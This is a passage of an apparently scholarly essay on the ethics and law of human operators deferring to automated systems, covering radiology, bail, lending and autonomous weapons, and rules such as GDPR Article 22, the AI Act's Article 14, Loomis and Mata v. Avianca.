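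Operators may feel less responsible than they are. Cummings argues that a computer interface can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves psychologically from their actions. Her example is APACHE, a program that hospitals use to estimate when further treatment would be futile. Its designers recommend it only for consultation. But if its predictions have been consistently accurate, overworked staff may come to treat them as decisions and tell themselves that the computer turned off the life support.

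Cummings's evidence is mostly indirect. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. Cummings reports that 70% refused when they could see the person, compared with 35% when the person was out of sight and contact. This suggests that distance from a victim makes it easier to harm him, but no computer was advising the participants. In a 1997 study of 29 male computer science students, their answers suggested that they held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. This opinion about blame doesn't show that the students would have acted less carefully themselves.

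Cummings also criticises a military planning tool whose help feature is a cheerful cartoon dog, because it could make planning an attack feel like a game. She suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision, since people tend to feel less responsible when they work in groups. This could do harm in a hospital, where a second radiologist might catch an error that the first missed.

A moral buffer makes an operator feel less responsible but doesn't reduce her actual responsibility. A doctor who could have questioned APACHE's prediction is just as answerable for ending treatment, even if she felt that the decision wasn't hers. But designers or managers who encourage that feeling share responsibility for the carelessness it leads to.

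People can also make the opposite mistake and blame an operator for more than she could control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Cummings attributes that accident largely to the control room, which presented information in such a complex way that it overwhelmed the operators.

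The same operator can feel too little responsibility before an accident and take too much of the blame after it. A hospital might assure its staff that the software is reliable and that they needn't worry about individual labels, and then point to a radiologist's signature when a patient dies.

But a person who takes the blame isn't always a scapegoat. If the radiologist's colleague had ten minutes and a working image viewer and still never opened the scan, she had considerable control over what happened. To decide whether the blame is fair, investigators need to know what she could have noticed and done in the time she had, and what the hospital and the designer could have done earlier.

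### Accepting the post

A radiologist who can't check labels at the pace her hospital sets might have been able to turn the job down. If she took it knowing that she couldn't do it safely, the pace doesn't seem to excuse her, just as bad brakes don't excuse a driver who knew about them when he took the van out.

This comparison works only if she knew what the job would involve and had a reasonable alternative. The hospital may have introduced the software years after she joined, or assured her at the interview that there would be time to check. A specialist with several other offers can refuse a dangerous post much more easily than a newly qualified doctor with debts and no other offers.

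The job may also do patients more good than harm. In the earlier worked example, the system is right about 95% of nodules and the radiologist about 85%. If she only approves labels, her patients will get more accurate readings than if she works without the system, although she might still send too many patients with cancer home. So she has not necessarily wronged them by taking the job. The greater problem is that they will probably assume from her signature that a doctor has examined the scan. She is responsible for that impression even if she can't change the pace of work. She can refuse to certify that she has reviewed scans she hasn't opened, and tell her managers how little checking her approval involves.

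An operator might reply that if she refused the job, someone less careful would take it. That can be a good reason to accept, especially if she intends to report errors, but it is a poor reason to keep approving decisions that she has grounds to believe are seriously harming people. This applies whether the decisions are about scans or, as in the reports about Lavender, military targets.

Operators often bear more responsibility for staying in a job than for accepting it. Rooksby points out that most employees aren't under pressure all the time, so they have some time to think about their conditions, notice oddities in the system and report them. After a year, the radiologist will know how long she gets for each scan and whether anyone acts on reports of errors. If she has said nothing, she is partly responsible for the errors that a report would have prevented, unless speaking up would have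 put her job at risk. If she reported the problem and the hospital ignored her, the hospital is mainly responsible for the next cancer it misses, but she still has to decide whether to keep signing off on scans.

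## The duty to judge the case oneself

A radiologist can be careful, free from pressure and fully self-governing, and still fail her patient when she follows a system against her own reading of his scan. Jovchevski and colleagues think she fails him because she can't properly explain why she sent him home. This is a moral argument in their sense, unlike their arguments about autonomy. It rests on answerability, which means owing the people a decision affects a justification in terms of reasons one can give. The argument runs roughly as follows:

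1. When a decision gravely affects someone, a person who is answerable for it owes them a justification.
2. The justification must rest on first-order reasons about their own case.
3. An operator who follows a system despite evidence she knows about can offer only a second-order reason, which is that the system is usually right.
4. So she can't give the justification she owes.

Jovchevski and colleagues imagine an operator who admits there was evidence against the output but says she trusted the system because it had generally proved reliable. They consider this justification insufficient "on its own" where fundamental human interests are at stake. She may still follow the system, but she has to reflect critically on the decision and make it her own.

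If the argument works, even a patient whose nodule was benign has been wronged, because he hasn't received the justification he was due, though he has suffered no harm. Deference would then be a different kind of wrong from negligence and recklessness, which are both about risk.

### The dignity objection to autonomous weapons

The idea that a person must answer for grave decisions comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. Heyns (2017) separates whether such weapons can target as well as soldiers do from whether anyone should use them even if they can. He thinks it is wrong in itself to let a machine decide who dies, including when the target is an enemy soldier whom the laws of war allow others to kill. Unlike an objection based only on mistakes, his would still apply if the weapons improved.

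International law prohibits "arbitrary" killing. Drawing on the philosopher Peter Asaro, Heyns argues that people have no authority to use lethal force without applying their minds to it, and so have none to delegate to a machine. Whoever programs or activates the weapon decides in advance and in the abstract. He compares this with a mandatory death penalty, where a legislature orders judges to sentence to death everyone who meets certain criteria, and judges may not consider whether a particular person should die. He adds that killing by algorithm treats people as objects to destroy and removes even the faint hope of appealing to an attacker's humanity.

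Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, is more cautious. He starts from Thomas Nagel's view that soldiers must treat even their enemies as persons, which requires some relationship between killer and killed. When a weapon chooses its own target, nobody seems to have that relationship with the person killed. But Sparrow points out that the robot may be a tool of the officer who launches it. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away doesn't know whom he will kill either, and most people don't think this alone makes cruise missiles wrong.

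Sparrow therefore relies on convention. Mutilating a dead enemy causes him no suffering, but it expresses contempt for him, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on shared understandings. He cites a survey that found widespread hostility to robots with a licence to kill, and takes it to mean that most people think such a death degrades the victim. He admits that this makes the case much weaker than critics of the weapons might like. The hostility could also come from fear of malfunctions, and could fade as people get used to the weapons.

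Both writers discuss weapons that attack without a human decision, whereas a deferring operator makes one. But Heyns wants someone to conclude that force is necessary in this particular case, as far as possible. The operator who notices children's bicycles on the roof of a car, and approves the attack because the drone classifies the car as military, has applied his mind to the car but acts on a view about the drone. It is hard to see how that would satisfy Heyns.

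### Medicine, courts and lending

Heyns doesn't extend his objection to every machine that affects who lives. He considers a self-driving car very different from a weapon, even though it may have to "choose" whom to hit, because its designers intend it to avoid harm. By that test, software that reads scans is more like the car, because a radiologist who discharges a patient isn't using force against him and wants him to live.

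Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, nevertheless applies the dignity objection to doctors and judges. She argues that people are entitled to "recognition respect", Stephen Darwall's term for the respect due to someone simply as a person. When a court imposes a life sentence or an insurer refuses to pay for a life-saving treatment, someone should understand what the decision means for the person affected, make it, and tell them. Doctors and judges owe this to their patients and defendants because of their existing relationship. A machine can't provide this respect, even if human experts would agree with all its conclusions.

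Many patients would want this from a doctor, but she can provide most of it without determining herself whether the nodule is malignant. When a laboratory has identified cancer cells, the doctor who tells the patient can still understand what the news means for him and take responsibility for his treatment. Susienka objects to passing on an output without endorsing it for the person concerned, but a radiologist can endorse a label she has good reason to trust. Susienka also claims that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probabilities. Like Allport's objection to statistical prediction, this claim would count equally against the radiologist's own reading.

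The dignity objection is also harder to accept in medicine because respecting a patient's dignity might lead to his death. Heyns would prohibit autonomous weapons even if they made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Sparrow argues that even if civilians in a war zone preferred the safer weapon, their consent would be more or less coerced, because the attacking army poses both threats and is in effect telling them to accept the robots or face its poorly trained 19-year-olds. A hospital didn't cause its patient's cancer. If he prefers the more accurate reading, nobody has coerced him, and the hospital would need a very good reason to give him a less accurate one for the sake of his dignity.

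Courts are closer to the military case. A defendant who prefers an algorithm to a prejudiced judge is choosing between two things the state might do to him, and the state should be dealing with the prejudice. A sentence is also something one person deliberately imposes on another. Heyns thinks people would reject computers as judges even if lawyers couldn't tell the computers' rulings from human ones.

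A bank that refuses a loan uses no force, and it doesn't owe everyone credit. The applicant can still lose a home or a business as a result, so he has a practical interest in the reasons, which could help him correct a mistake in his file or improve his chances next time. But a program that accurately listed the facts behind its decision would serve this interest better than a loan officer with a hunch.

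People in all three settings can therefore demand a justification, though on different grounds. The patient needs reasons so he can decide whether to accept the plan, the applicant needs them to challenge the refusal, and the defendant is owed them because the state is using its power against him. Only the defendant's claim depends much on a human having made the decision.

### Trial results and guidelines

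If a justification must rest on facts about the case, a lot of good medicine seems unjustified. Suppose a family doctor prescribes a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, because a guideline recommends it for patients with a certain level of risk. She has never seen the trial data and couldn't check the statistics if she had. When the patient asks why he should take it, she says that in the trials, fewer people like him had heart attacks if they took the drug. Few people would say she has wronged him by relying on the guideline.

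Jovchevski and colleagues could reply that her reason is first-order because it is a fact about the drug and about him: the drug lowers the risk for people like him, and she has merely learned this from others. This is true, but the radiologist can describe the label in the same way. If 1% of the nodules the system labels benign turn out to be malignant, she can tell the patient that his nodule is one of those with a 1% rate of malignancy. This is a fact about his nodule in the same sense that a negative blood test is a fact about his blood. Whether her reason is first-order or second-order therefore seems to depend largely on how she words it.

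Guidelines also differ from labels in that the committee behind a guideline normally publishes its reasons, so other experts can criticise them and the doctor can look them up. A label applies to a single nodule, and perhaps nobody can say what led to it. This is a good reason to want systems that explain their outputs, but it doesn't show that the radiologist must be able to explain them herself.

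A patient might also prefer the most accurate verdict available, with or without a justification. If his doctor owes him the justification, he can presumably release her from giving it. *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority* (Dowding 2023) cites evidence that people generally say in surveys that they want to make their own medical decisions, but seem to want professionals to tell them what treatment to have when they actually fall ill. Such patients may need less explanation than the answerability argument demands. But a patient who wants his doctor to decide isn't necessarily asking her to follow a program she disagrees with, and he can release her from explaining why she followed it only if he knows about the disagreement.

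The comparison with guidelines also suggests what is wrong with the radiologist's decision. A doctor who trusts the guideline because it is usually right, and so prescribes another statin to a patient who has already suffered serious muscle damage from statins, makes an obvious mistake. She was entitled to rely on the guideline until she knew something about the patient that might make it wrong for him.

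### Answering the evidence

A defender of the answerability argument can therefore give up the strict demand for first-order reasons and require only that an operator who has seen evidence against an output address that evidence. Citing the system's general record isn't enough.

Suppose the patient asks about the spikes on his nodule. If the radiologist says that the system is right 95% of the time, she hasn't answered him, because she could have said the same to every patient, whatever their scans looked like. She could instead say that the system examines the edges of nodules too, and that only two of the 400 spiky nodules it labelled benign turned out to be malignant. This answer is still about the system's reliability, but it explains why the spikes didn't change her decision and puts his risk at about 0.5%. If he is a heavy smoker and the 400 cases included hardly any smokers, she still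 has to explain why his smoking didn't change her decision.

This seems to be what the patient can reasonably demand, so the requirement that justifications rest on first-order reasons is too strict as it stands. An operator who defers can therefore sometimes meet the patient's demand, depending on how much she knows about the system. The radiologist in the original case apparently knows only that the system is a better authority than she is.

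The demand is stricter in court. Imagine a district where 95% of the people the police charge are guilty, and a defendant there calls a witness who says the defendant was in another city. A judge may not convict him because the police are usually right, since that would justify convicting everyone they charged and make trials pointless. The defendant is entitled to have the court consider what he says, whether or not doing so makes verdicts more accurate. A patient has no obvious equivalent claim. He wants to know whether he has cancer, and the evidence on his scan matters to him only because it helps answer that question. In medicine, the duty to answer the evidence is mainly a safeguard against missing an exception.

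Someone who cares only about accuracy might object that this duty will make operators override good systems too often, as most of the judges in the bail study did. But an operator who can't answer the evidence can find out what information the program received, ask a colleague or order another scan, rather than follow her own opinion. These checks take time, and in the earlier worked example the radiologist would dispute about 925 "benign" labels in every 10,000 scans. Where the stakes are lower, so many checks might not be worthwhile.

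The duty could also become a formality in which the clinician types "spikes noted" and signs the discharge. The patient would still not know why the spikes made no difference.

### Empty approval and open delegation

Jovchevski and colleagues claim that an error is morally more troubling when an operator makes it by deferring to a machine than when a machine openly given authority over life and death makes the same error. They say that people stay in the loop so that someone exercises moral judgment about those affected, and an operator who simply approves the machine's output undermines that purpose.

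This claim is in some tension with the dignity objection. If respect for patients requires a human decision, a hospital that openly hands the decision to software doesn't provide one. The radiologist at least looked at the scan and thought about the patient, and it would be odd if this attempt, however poor, were more disrespectful than no attempt.

Empty approval can be worse than none because it misleads people. Suppose one hospital tells patients that only software reads their scans. Another says that a doctor checks every result, but she always approves the software's label. Both use the same software, so they miss the same cancers. But only patients at the first hospital know that they might want a second reading, because those at the second have been told they already have one. The second hospital also has a doctor to blame when something goes wrong. Susienka shares this worry about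 human sign-off, and doubts that people with the power to override a system would use it often.

If the second hospital told patients how rarely its doctor disagrees with the software, most of the difference would disappear. The arrangement might even be better than full delegation if the doctor caught an occasional gross error, such as a label on the wrong patient's scan.

An operator who saw the evidence and ignored it could have prevented the harm, so she may also deserve more blame than anyone deserves for a machine's unforeseeable mistake. But her greater blame doesn't make the arrangement worse for the patient. If a hospital removes the only person who might have noticed the spikes, the fact that nobody is then to blame doesn't count in the hospital's favor.

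### Taking moral verdicts on trust

So far the radiologist has deferred on a question of fact, whether the nodule is malignant. Many philosophers think it much stranger to defer on a moral question. Alison Hills describes a woman named Eleanor who enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Believing the same friend about train times would not be odd.

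Hills's explanation is that Eleanor lacks moral understanding. She may *know* that eating meat is wrong, but she can't say why or work out whether wearing leather shoes is wrong too. If she gives up meat, she does it because her friend said so, not for the reasons that make eating meat wrong. Sarah McGrath finds such cases puzzling, because if there are moral truths, some people should be better than others at finding them. One partial explanation she explores is that people have no independent way to check whose moral judgments are reliable, whereas they can check a forecast against the next day's weather.

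People do ask each other for moral advice. In an example from Paulina Sliwa, a couple ask their siblings whether it is acceptable for the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding. Dowding replies that the couple are partly asking about facts, such as how the parents would react, and partly looking for reassurance about a decision that is still theirs to make.

David Enoch defends full moral deference with a harder case, which Dowding discusses. Whenever a war breaks out, the narrator thinks his country is in the right, and within weeks he is ashamed of having thought so. His colleague Alon knows no more of the facts but opposes each of these wars from the start. When another war begins, the narrator again believes it is justified, and he has to cast the deciding vote on funding it. Enoch says he should vote as Alon would, because relying on his own judgment would expose other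 people to a needlessly high risk of being wronged, and what happens to them matters more than his moral understanding.

Dowding accepts that the narrator should vote against the war but denies that this makes Alon a moral expert. The only evidence that Alon was right about earlier wars is that the narrator came to agree with him. On Dowding's reading, Alon simply stays calm while others are swept up in patriotism, and the narrator trusts him to predict what the narrator will think after calming down.

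Even if Dowding is right, he has conceded the practical point that people should sometimes act on someone else's moral verdict against their own. Enoch's reason for this also supports deferring to systems. If a radiologist insists on her own judgment when she knows it is worse than the system's, she puts her patient at risk for the sake of her own understanding. But the narrator can assess Alon's past moral verdicts for himself, and operators rarely have such a record for software. A later scan can show whether a nodule was malignant but not whether a 5% risk of cancer was acceptable.

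### The values in a label

This matters because labels such as "benign" and "high risk" usually contain an answer to both kinds of question. The cut-off behind a label reflects a view about which mistakes are worse, and one can work out what that view is. Let *M* be the harm of a missed cancer, *N* the harm of a needless follow-up and *c* the probability of cancer above which the program labels a nodule suspicious. If doctors follow up only suspicious nodules, and these are the only harms that count, the cut-off makes sense only if

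M / N = (1 − c) / c.

A cut-off of 5% implies that a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless follow-up. At 1% it is 99 times as bad, and at 10% it is nine times as bad.

The same calculation applies to bail. If a program labels defendants high-risk when they have more than a 20% chance of reoffending, and a judge detains everyone with that label, she treats releasing someone who would reoffend as four times as bad as jailing someone who wouldn't. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. His ratio would put the cut-off at about 91%. He was writing about criminal guilt, not bail, so a judge needn't adopt his figure, but she should notice how far below it the program's cut-off is.

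A lender may set the cut-off without considering the applicant's interests at all. Susienka describes a credit program that aims to protect the bank from bad loans, even if it turns away some people who would have repaid. Suppose the bank earns £10 on a loan if the borrower repays and loses £90 if he defaults. It will lend only if the chance of default is below 10%. An applicant with a 12% chance is classed as "high-risk" although he would very probably repay, and the bank's calculation doesn't include the harm to him of being refused.

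Cut-offs also raise questions about fairness between groups. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 defendants in one group would reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in another. A program labels 500 people in the first group high-risk, of whom 300 would reoffend, and 200 in the second, of whom 120 would. In both groups, the high-risk label is right for 60% of the people who receive it, and the program identifies 60% of the future reoffenders. But among the people who would *not* reoffend, it labels 40% of the first group high-risk and only 10% of the second. We cannot decide whether this is fair by measuring accuracy. A similar dispute surrounds the risk-scoring program COMPAS. Susienka reports that it wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones. The company that owns it rejects many of the criticisms, and she notes that much seems to depend on which conception of fairness one uses.

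If each operator chose her own cut-off, patients with the same risk would get different treatment depending on who was on duty, so someone has to set a common one. Dowding distinguishes between authority that comes from knowing more about a subject and "governance authority", which people grant because they need somebody to coordinate them. A hospital committee can have governance authority over the cut-off without any special insight into how bad a missed cancer is. It can publish its reasons, and doctors and patients can challenge them. A radiologist who would prefer 3% can reasonably follow the committee's 5%.

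A cut-off that a software company chose without telling anyone has no such authority. If the radiologist treats it as settled, when she defers about a fact she also lets the company decide how much risk her patient should bear. The people who chose the cut-off have never met him and may not have thought much about the question.

### Doctors, judges and soldiers

How far an operator may defer also depends on her role. Doctors may defer the most because they and their patients usually want the same thing. If a system finds more cancers, following it serves the patient, and he can agree to it. But the doctor can't let the system choose which risks he should run without his agreement, because that choice isn't entirely hers.

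Judges exercise power over people who haven't agreed to it, and they answer to victims and the public as well as to the defendant. A judge may rightly defer to a laboratory about DNA, but she has much less freedom to defer to a risk score about the length of a prison sentence, because the sentence depends on what the defendant deserves as well as on what he is likely to do. Susienka adds that a judge who has to apply a law to a particular person keeps asking whether the law is a good one, a question that would never come up in an automated court. This is a reason to have human judges even where software would reach the same verdicts, although not all judges ask that question.

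Soldiers answer to their superiors, to courts and the public, and to the families of civilians they kill by mistake, but they don't explain themselves to the people they are about to shoot. They may have only seconds to decide. Heyns allows for this by requiring human deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, rather than before every shot. Commanders must also judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Heyns doubts that a computer could do this reliably, because a target's military importance keeps changing and the decision is partly a value judgment.

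A soldier's freedom to defer depends on what the system recommends. A frightened soldier may shoot at a figure he can't identify, while a machine with no survival instinct can wait, so he often has good reason to trust a recommendation to hold fire. But he shouldn't defer to a recommendation to shoot if he sees evidence that the target is a civilian and can't rebut it. The laws of war require him to presume that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt, and such evidence clearly creates doubt. He also can't justify shooting by saying that the system makes fewer mistakes than other soldiers do. Sparrow points out that negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants isn't justified by the fact that others typically kill three.

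These objections leave a duty narrower than judging every case oneself, which applies when a decision gravely affects someone and the operator has noticed serious evidence against the system's output. She must not act on the output against that person's interests unless she can explain why the evidence doesn't change what she should do. Her explanation can draw on the system's record in cases with the same kind of evidence, but its general record is not enough. If she can't find an explanation in time, she should choose the more cautious option where there is one. She also shouldn't rely on a label to decide how much risk someone else must bear, unless that person or a body with the authority to decide has accepted the cut-off used to assign it.

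The radiologist in the original case breaches this duty because she can tell her patient only that the system is a better authority than she is. She would have met it if she had known how rarely the system is wrong about spiky nodules in heavy smokers, and if the patient or the hospital had accepted that level of risk. She could then have deferred to the system and sent him home, even though the nodule still looked malignant to her.

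## Human judgment in law and professional rules

Most laws on automated decisions would not be broken by a radiologist who sees a spiky nodule, follows the system's label anyway and can't explain why the spikes made no difference. Lawmakers have worried more about decisions that no person takes part in, or that someone approves without looking. Depending on the rule, the person who decides may have to be present, have the power to override the system, examine the evidence, or judge the case for herself. An operator who examines the evidence and then defers to the system meets the first three requirements, so her deference could violate only the fourth.

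### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

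Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company could get around the literal wording by having an employee approve every output. Under guidelines that the European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, however, the employee's involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture. The employee should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

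In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice considered another way to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. A lender refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her what her score was and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the decisions. The court held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22. Otherwise, the agency could avoid the article's requirements by calling its score merely preparatory, and the lender generally wouldn't have the information needed to explain the score.

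Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling rests on the German court's factual finding that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. But a high rate of agreement doesn't show that anyone deferred. Suppose three banks each refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. The ruling seems to treat them alike, even if loan officers at the first never open the files, those at the second disagree with many of the scores but give way, and those at the third study every file and find good reasons of their own for each refusal.

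It also puts the legal burden on the agency that produces the score. A loan officer who looks at the evidence and defers to the score breaks no rule himself, although the score may count as a decision if enough of his colleagues also defer to it. By analogy, Article 22 could apply to a hospital whose radiologists approve nearly every automated label. The conditions would then be stricter, because such a decision can use health data only with the patient's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

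The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would make the article weaker than a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop this change. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament has not yet agreed on its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing article still applies.

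### The AI Act

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the EU's AI Act mentions. The European Commission's current online version of *Article 14*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output.

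"Over-relying" describes the radiologist better than "automatically" does, since she stopped to think before she followed the label. But Article 14 would not prohibit what she did, because it requires the provider to make overriding possible and doesn't require her to override anything. If she knew about automation bias, understood the system's limits and could have rejected the label, the provider has met its obligation under the article. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and a hospital that employs an experienced radiologist has probably done that too.

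*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. Both criticisms seem right. A regulator can check whether the manual contains a warning about over-reliance, but not whether a radiologist remembers it during a busy shift. Awareness also may not help much, since wrong recommendations lowered the scores of even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

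Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This requires attention to the evidence and arguably some independent judgment. If each person would accept a false match 30% of the time, both will accept it 9% of the time if their errors are independent, but 30% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. The requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and a false match in those settings can deprive someone of their liberty.

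None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An amending law postponed them on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and decisions about welfare benefits. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, the date is August 2028.

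### Officials who surrender their discretion

English public law has an older rule that comes closer to prohibiting deference. When Parliament gives an official discretion, she must exercise it herself and may not commit in advance to a fixed answer. Lawyers call a breach of this rule fettering. Kazim and Tomlinson suggest that an official who "unreflectively follows" an automated prompt may be fettering her discretion.

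In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a case unrelated to the Israeli system of the same name, a company wanted to extract gravel from farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made a decision that Parliament had entrusted to the housing minister. An official who finds a claimant's evidence persuasive, but rejects the claim because the risk score is high, resembles the housing minister.

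The resemblance has limits. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1971), the House of Lords accepted that an official may follow a general policy if she is willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. Officials may also rely on expert advice. So an official who reads the claimant's evidence, considers how the score handles such cases and concludes that the score is probably right has listened and decided. She would break the rule if nothing the claimant said could have changed her decision. This is close to the test of whether an operator's trust responds to evidence, though the law applies it to protect the claimant.

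Kazim and Tomlinson identify two other grounds for challenging a decision: that the official failed to take account of relevant considerations, or breached the duty to inquire into the facts. These grounds are stronger against an official who never opened the file than against one who read it but gave its contents little weight, because courts normally let officials decide how much weight to give each consideration. Officials can also err by using an accurate score for a decision it wasn't designed to support, which could count as relying on an irrelevant consideration or as an error of fact.

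When Kazim and Tomlinson wrote in 2023, no court had applied these principles to automation bias. Some cases should be simple, since a claimant can point to a missing consideration without proving why the official missed it. Showing that an office has come to depend on a system is much harder. Kazim and Tomlinson think the best evidence would be data on how often officials depart from the system's prompts, but governments may not collect or publish this data.

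A claimant would need a lot of such data. Suppose that officials who judge each case properly would depart from a "high risk" flag 5% of the time. There would still be a 36% chance that they followed the flag in 20 cases in a row, so a run of that length proves little. The chance of a run of 200 would be only about 1 in 28,500, so such a run would be strong evidence that the officials were not judging each case. It still wouldn't show whether they had ignored the files or had read them and deferred to the flag.

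### Risk scores in sentencing

The best-known American ruling on risk scores, the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Loomis* (2016), requires a judge to have reasons for a sentence apart from the score. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high-risk rating from the risk-scoring program COMPAS and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. Loomis appealed, partly because the program's method was a trade secret and its assessment of him was based on data about groups.

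The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the determinative factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports that contain a COMPAS score must include a warning about its limits, including that studies had questioned whether it disproportionately classified minority offenders as higher risk.

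Suppose a judge reads convincing evidence that a defendant is unlikely to reoffend, but refuses probation because the program labels him high-risk. She has broken the *Loomis* rule if the label determined her decision. But she can usually cite other factors, such as an old conviction or the seriousness of the offence. An appeal court that sees only her explanation can't easily tell whether those factors persuaded her or she added them afterwards. In Loomis's own case, the court accepted that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

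In a concurring opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may consider a COMPAS score but not rely on it, a distinction that is clear on paper but hard to apply in a courtroom. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, also concurring, wrote that the court did not understand the program well enough, and that this had been a significant problem in deciding the case. Judges who must explain how much weight a score deserves need to know something about how the program works.

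### Human judgment over the use of force

The AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. In the United States, the central rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The version issued in January 2023 requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government has explained that the appropriate level varies and that human judgment doesn't require manual control of the weapon. It can consist of broader decisions about when, where and why to use the weapon.

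A commander who switches on an automatic missile defence can therefore supply the required judgment before any missile appears, and nobody has to assess each target. The directive also requires people who operate such weapons to use "appropriate care" and to obey the law of war. An operator who sees children's bicycles on a car and approves the drone's attack may well breach this requirement by ignoring the presumption of civilian status, but deferring to the drone would not itself be a breach.

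International talks have not produced a stricter rule. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any state can block agreement. Drafts have called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves open who must judge, at what stage, and what judgement would require of an operator with ten seconds to act. The negotiating group is due to report to a review conference in November 2026. Support for further talks is broad. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution that set up additional consultations.

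### Doctors' and lawyers' codes

Professional codes apply to the operator personally, whereas the data protection and AI rules mostly apply to organisations. The 2024 edition of the UK General Medical Council's *Good medical practice* requires doctors to "adequately assess" a patient's condition and to arrange suitable investigations where necessary. The Council also expects doctors to be able to explain and justify their decisions, and holds them responsible for those they make with new technologies such as AI.

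The colleague who never opened the scan has not assessed the patient. The radiologist did assess the patient but failed to arrange an investigation that her own assessment suggested was necessary. She could argue that the system's record made the investigation unnecessary, which may be a good argument if she means its record on nodules like this one. The code requires her to attend to the evidence and make a defensible judgment, but not to prefer her own reading to the system's. Of the rules considered here, it comes closest to the duty to answer the evidence.

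Rule 2.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which states adapt into their own binding codes, requires a lawyer to "exercise independent professional judgment". This seems to prohibit a lawyer from passing a program's advice on to a client while thinking it is wrong. But lawyers have traditionally understood independence as freedom from outside pressures and conflicting interests, so the rule may not settle how much a lawyer can trust a reliable tool.

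The association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024), on generative AI, bars lawyers from leaving tasks that need their professional judgment to a program alone. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task, so a lawyer who has tested a program on a routine job may need to check less of its output. This is sensible, because the programs would be useless if lawyers had to redo everything. A lawyer can therefore sometimes defer to a program without breaching the code, as long as she has good grounds for trusting it with that task.

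### Sanctions for relying on AI

*Mata v. Avianca*, a case in a New York federal court, shows how judges treat a lawyer who trusts a machine despite contrary evidence. Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline, and another lawyer at his firm signed a filing that cited court decisions the program had invented. The airline's lawyers wrote that they couldn't find several of the cases, and Schwartz himself had looked for one of them without success. He later testified that he had assumed the case was real but perhaps unpublished, and never thought ChatGPT could have made it up.

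One of the lawyers had searched for the case, failed to find it and decided that the AI program must be right. This looks like strong automation bias. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers have a gatekeeping role and must ensure that their filings are accurate. Under the federal rule he applied, a lawyer who signs a filing vouches for it after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

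The error began with Schwartz's trust in ChatGPT, but the court punished the lawyers in large part for what they did afterwards. Castel found that they had acted in bad faith, because they consciously avoided signs that the cases were false and misled the court when it asked questions. He wrote that matters would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem once the other side raised it.

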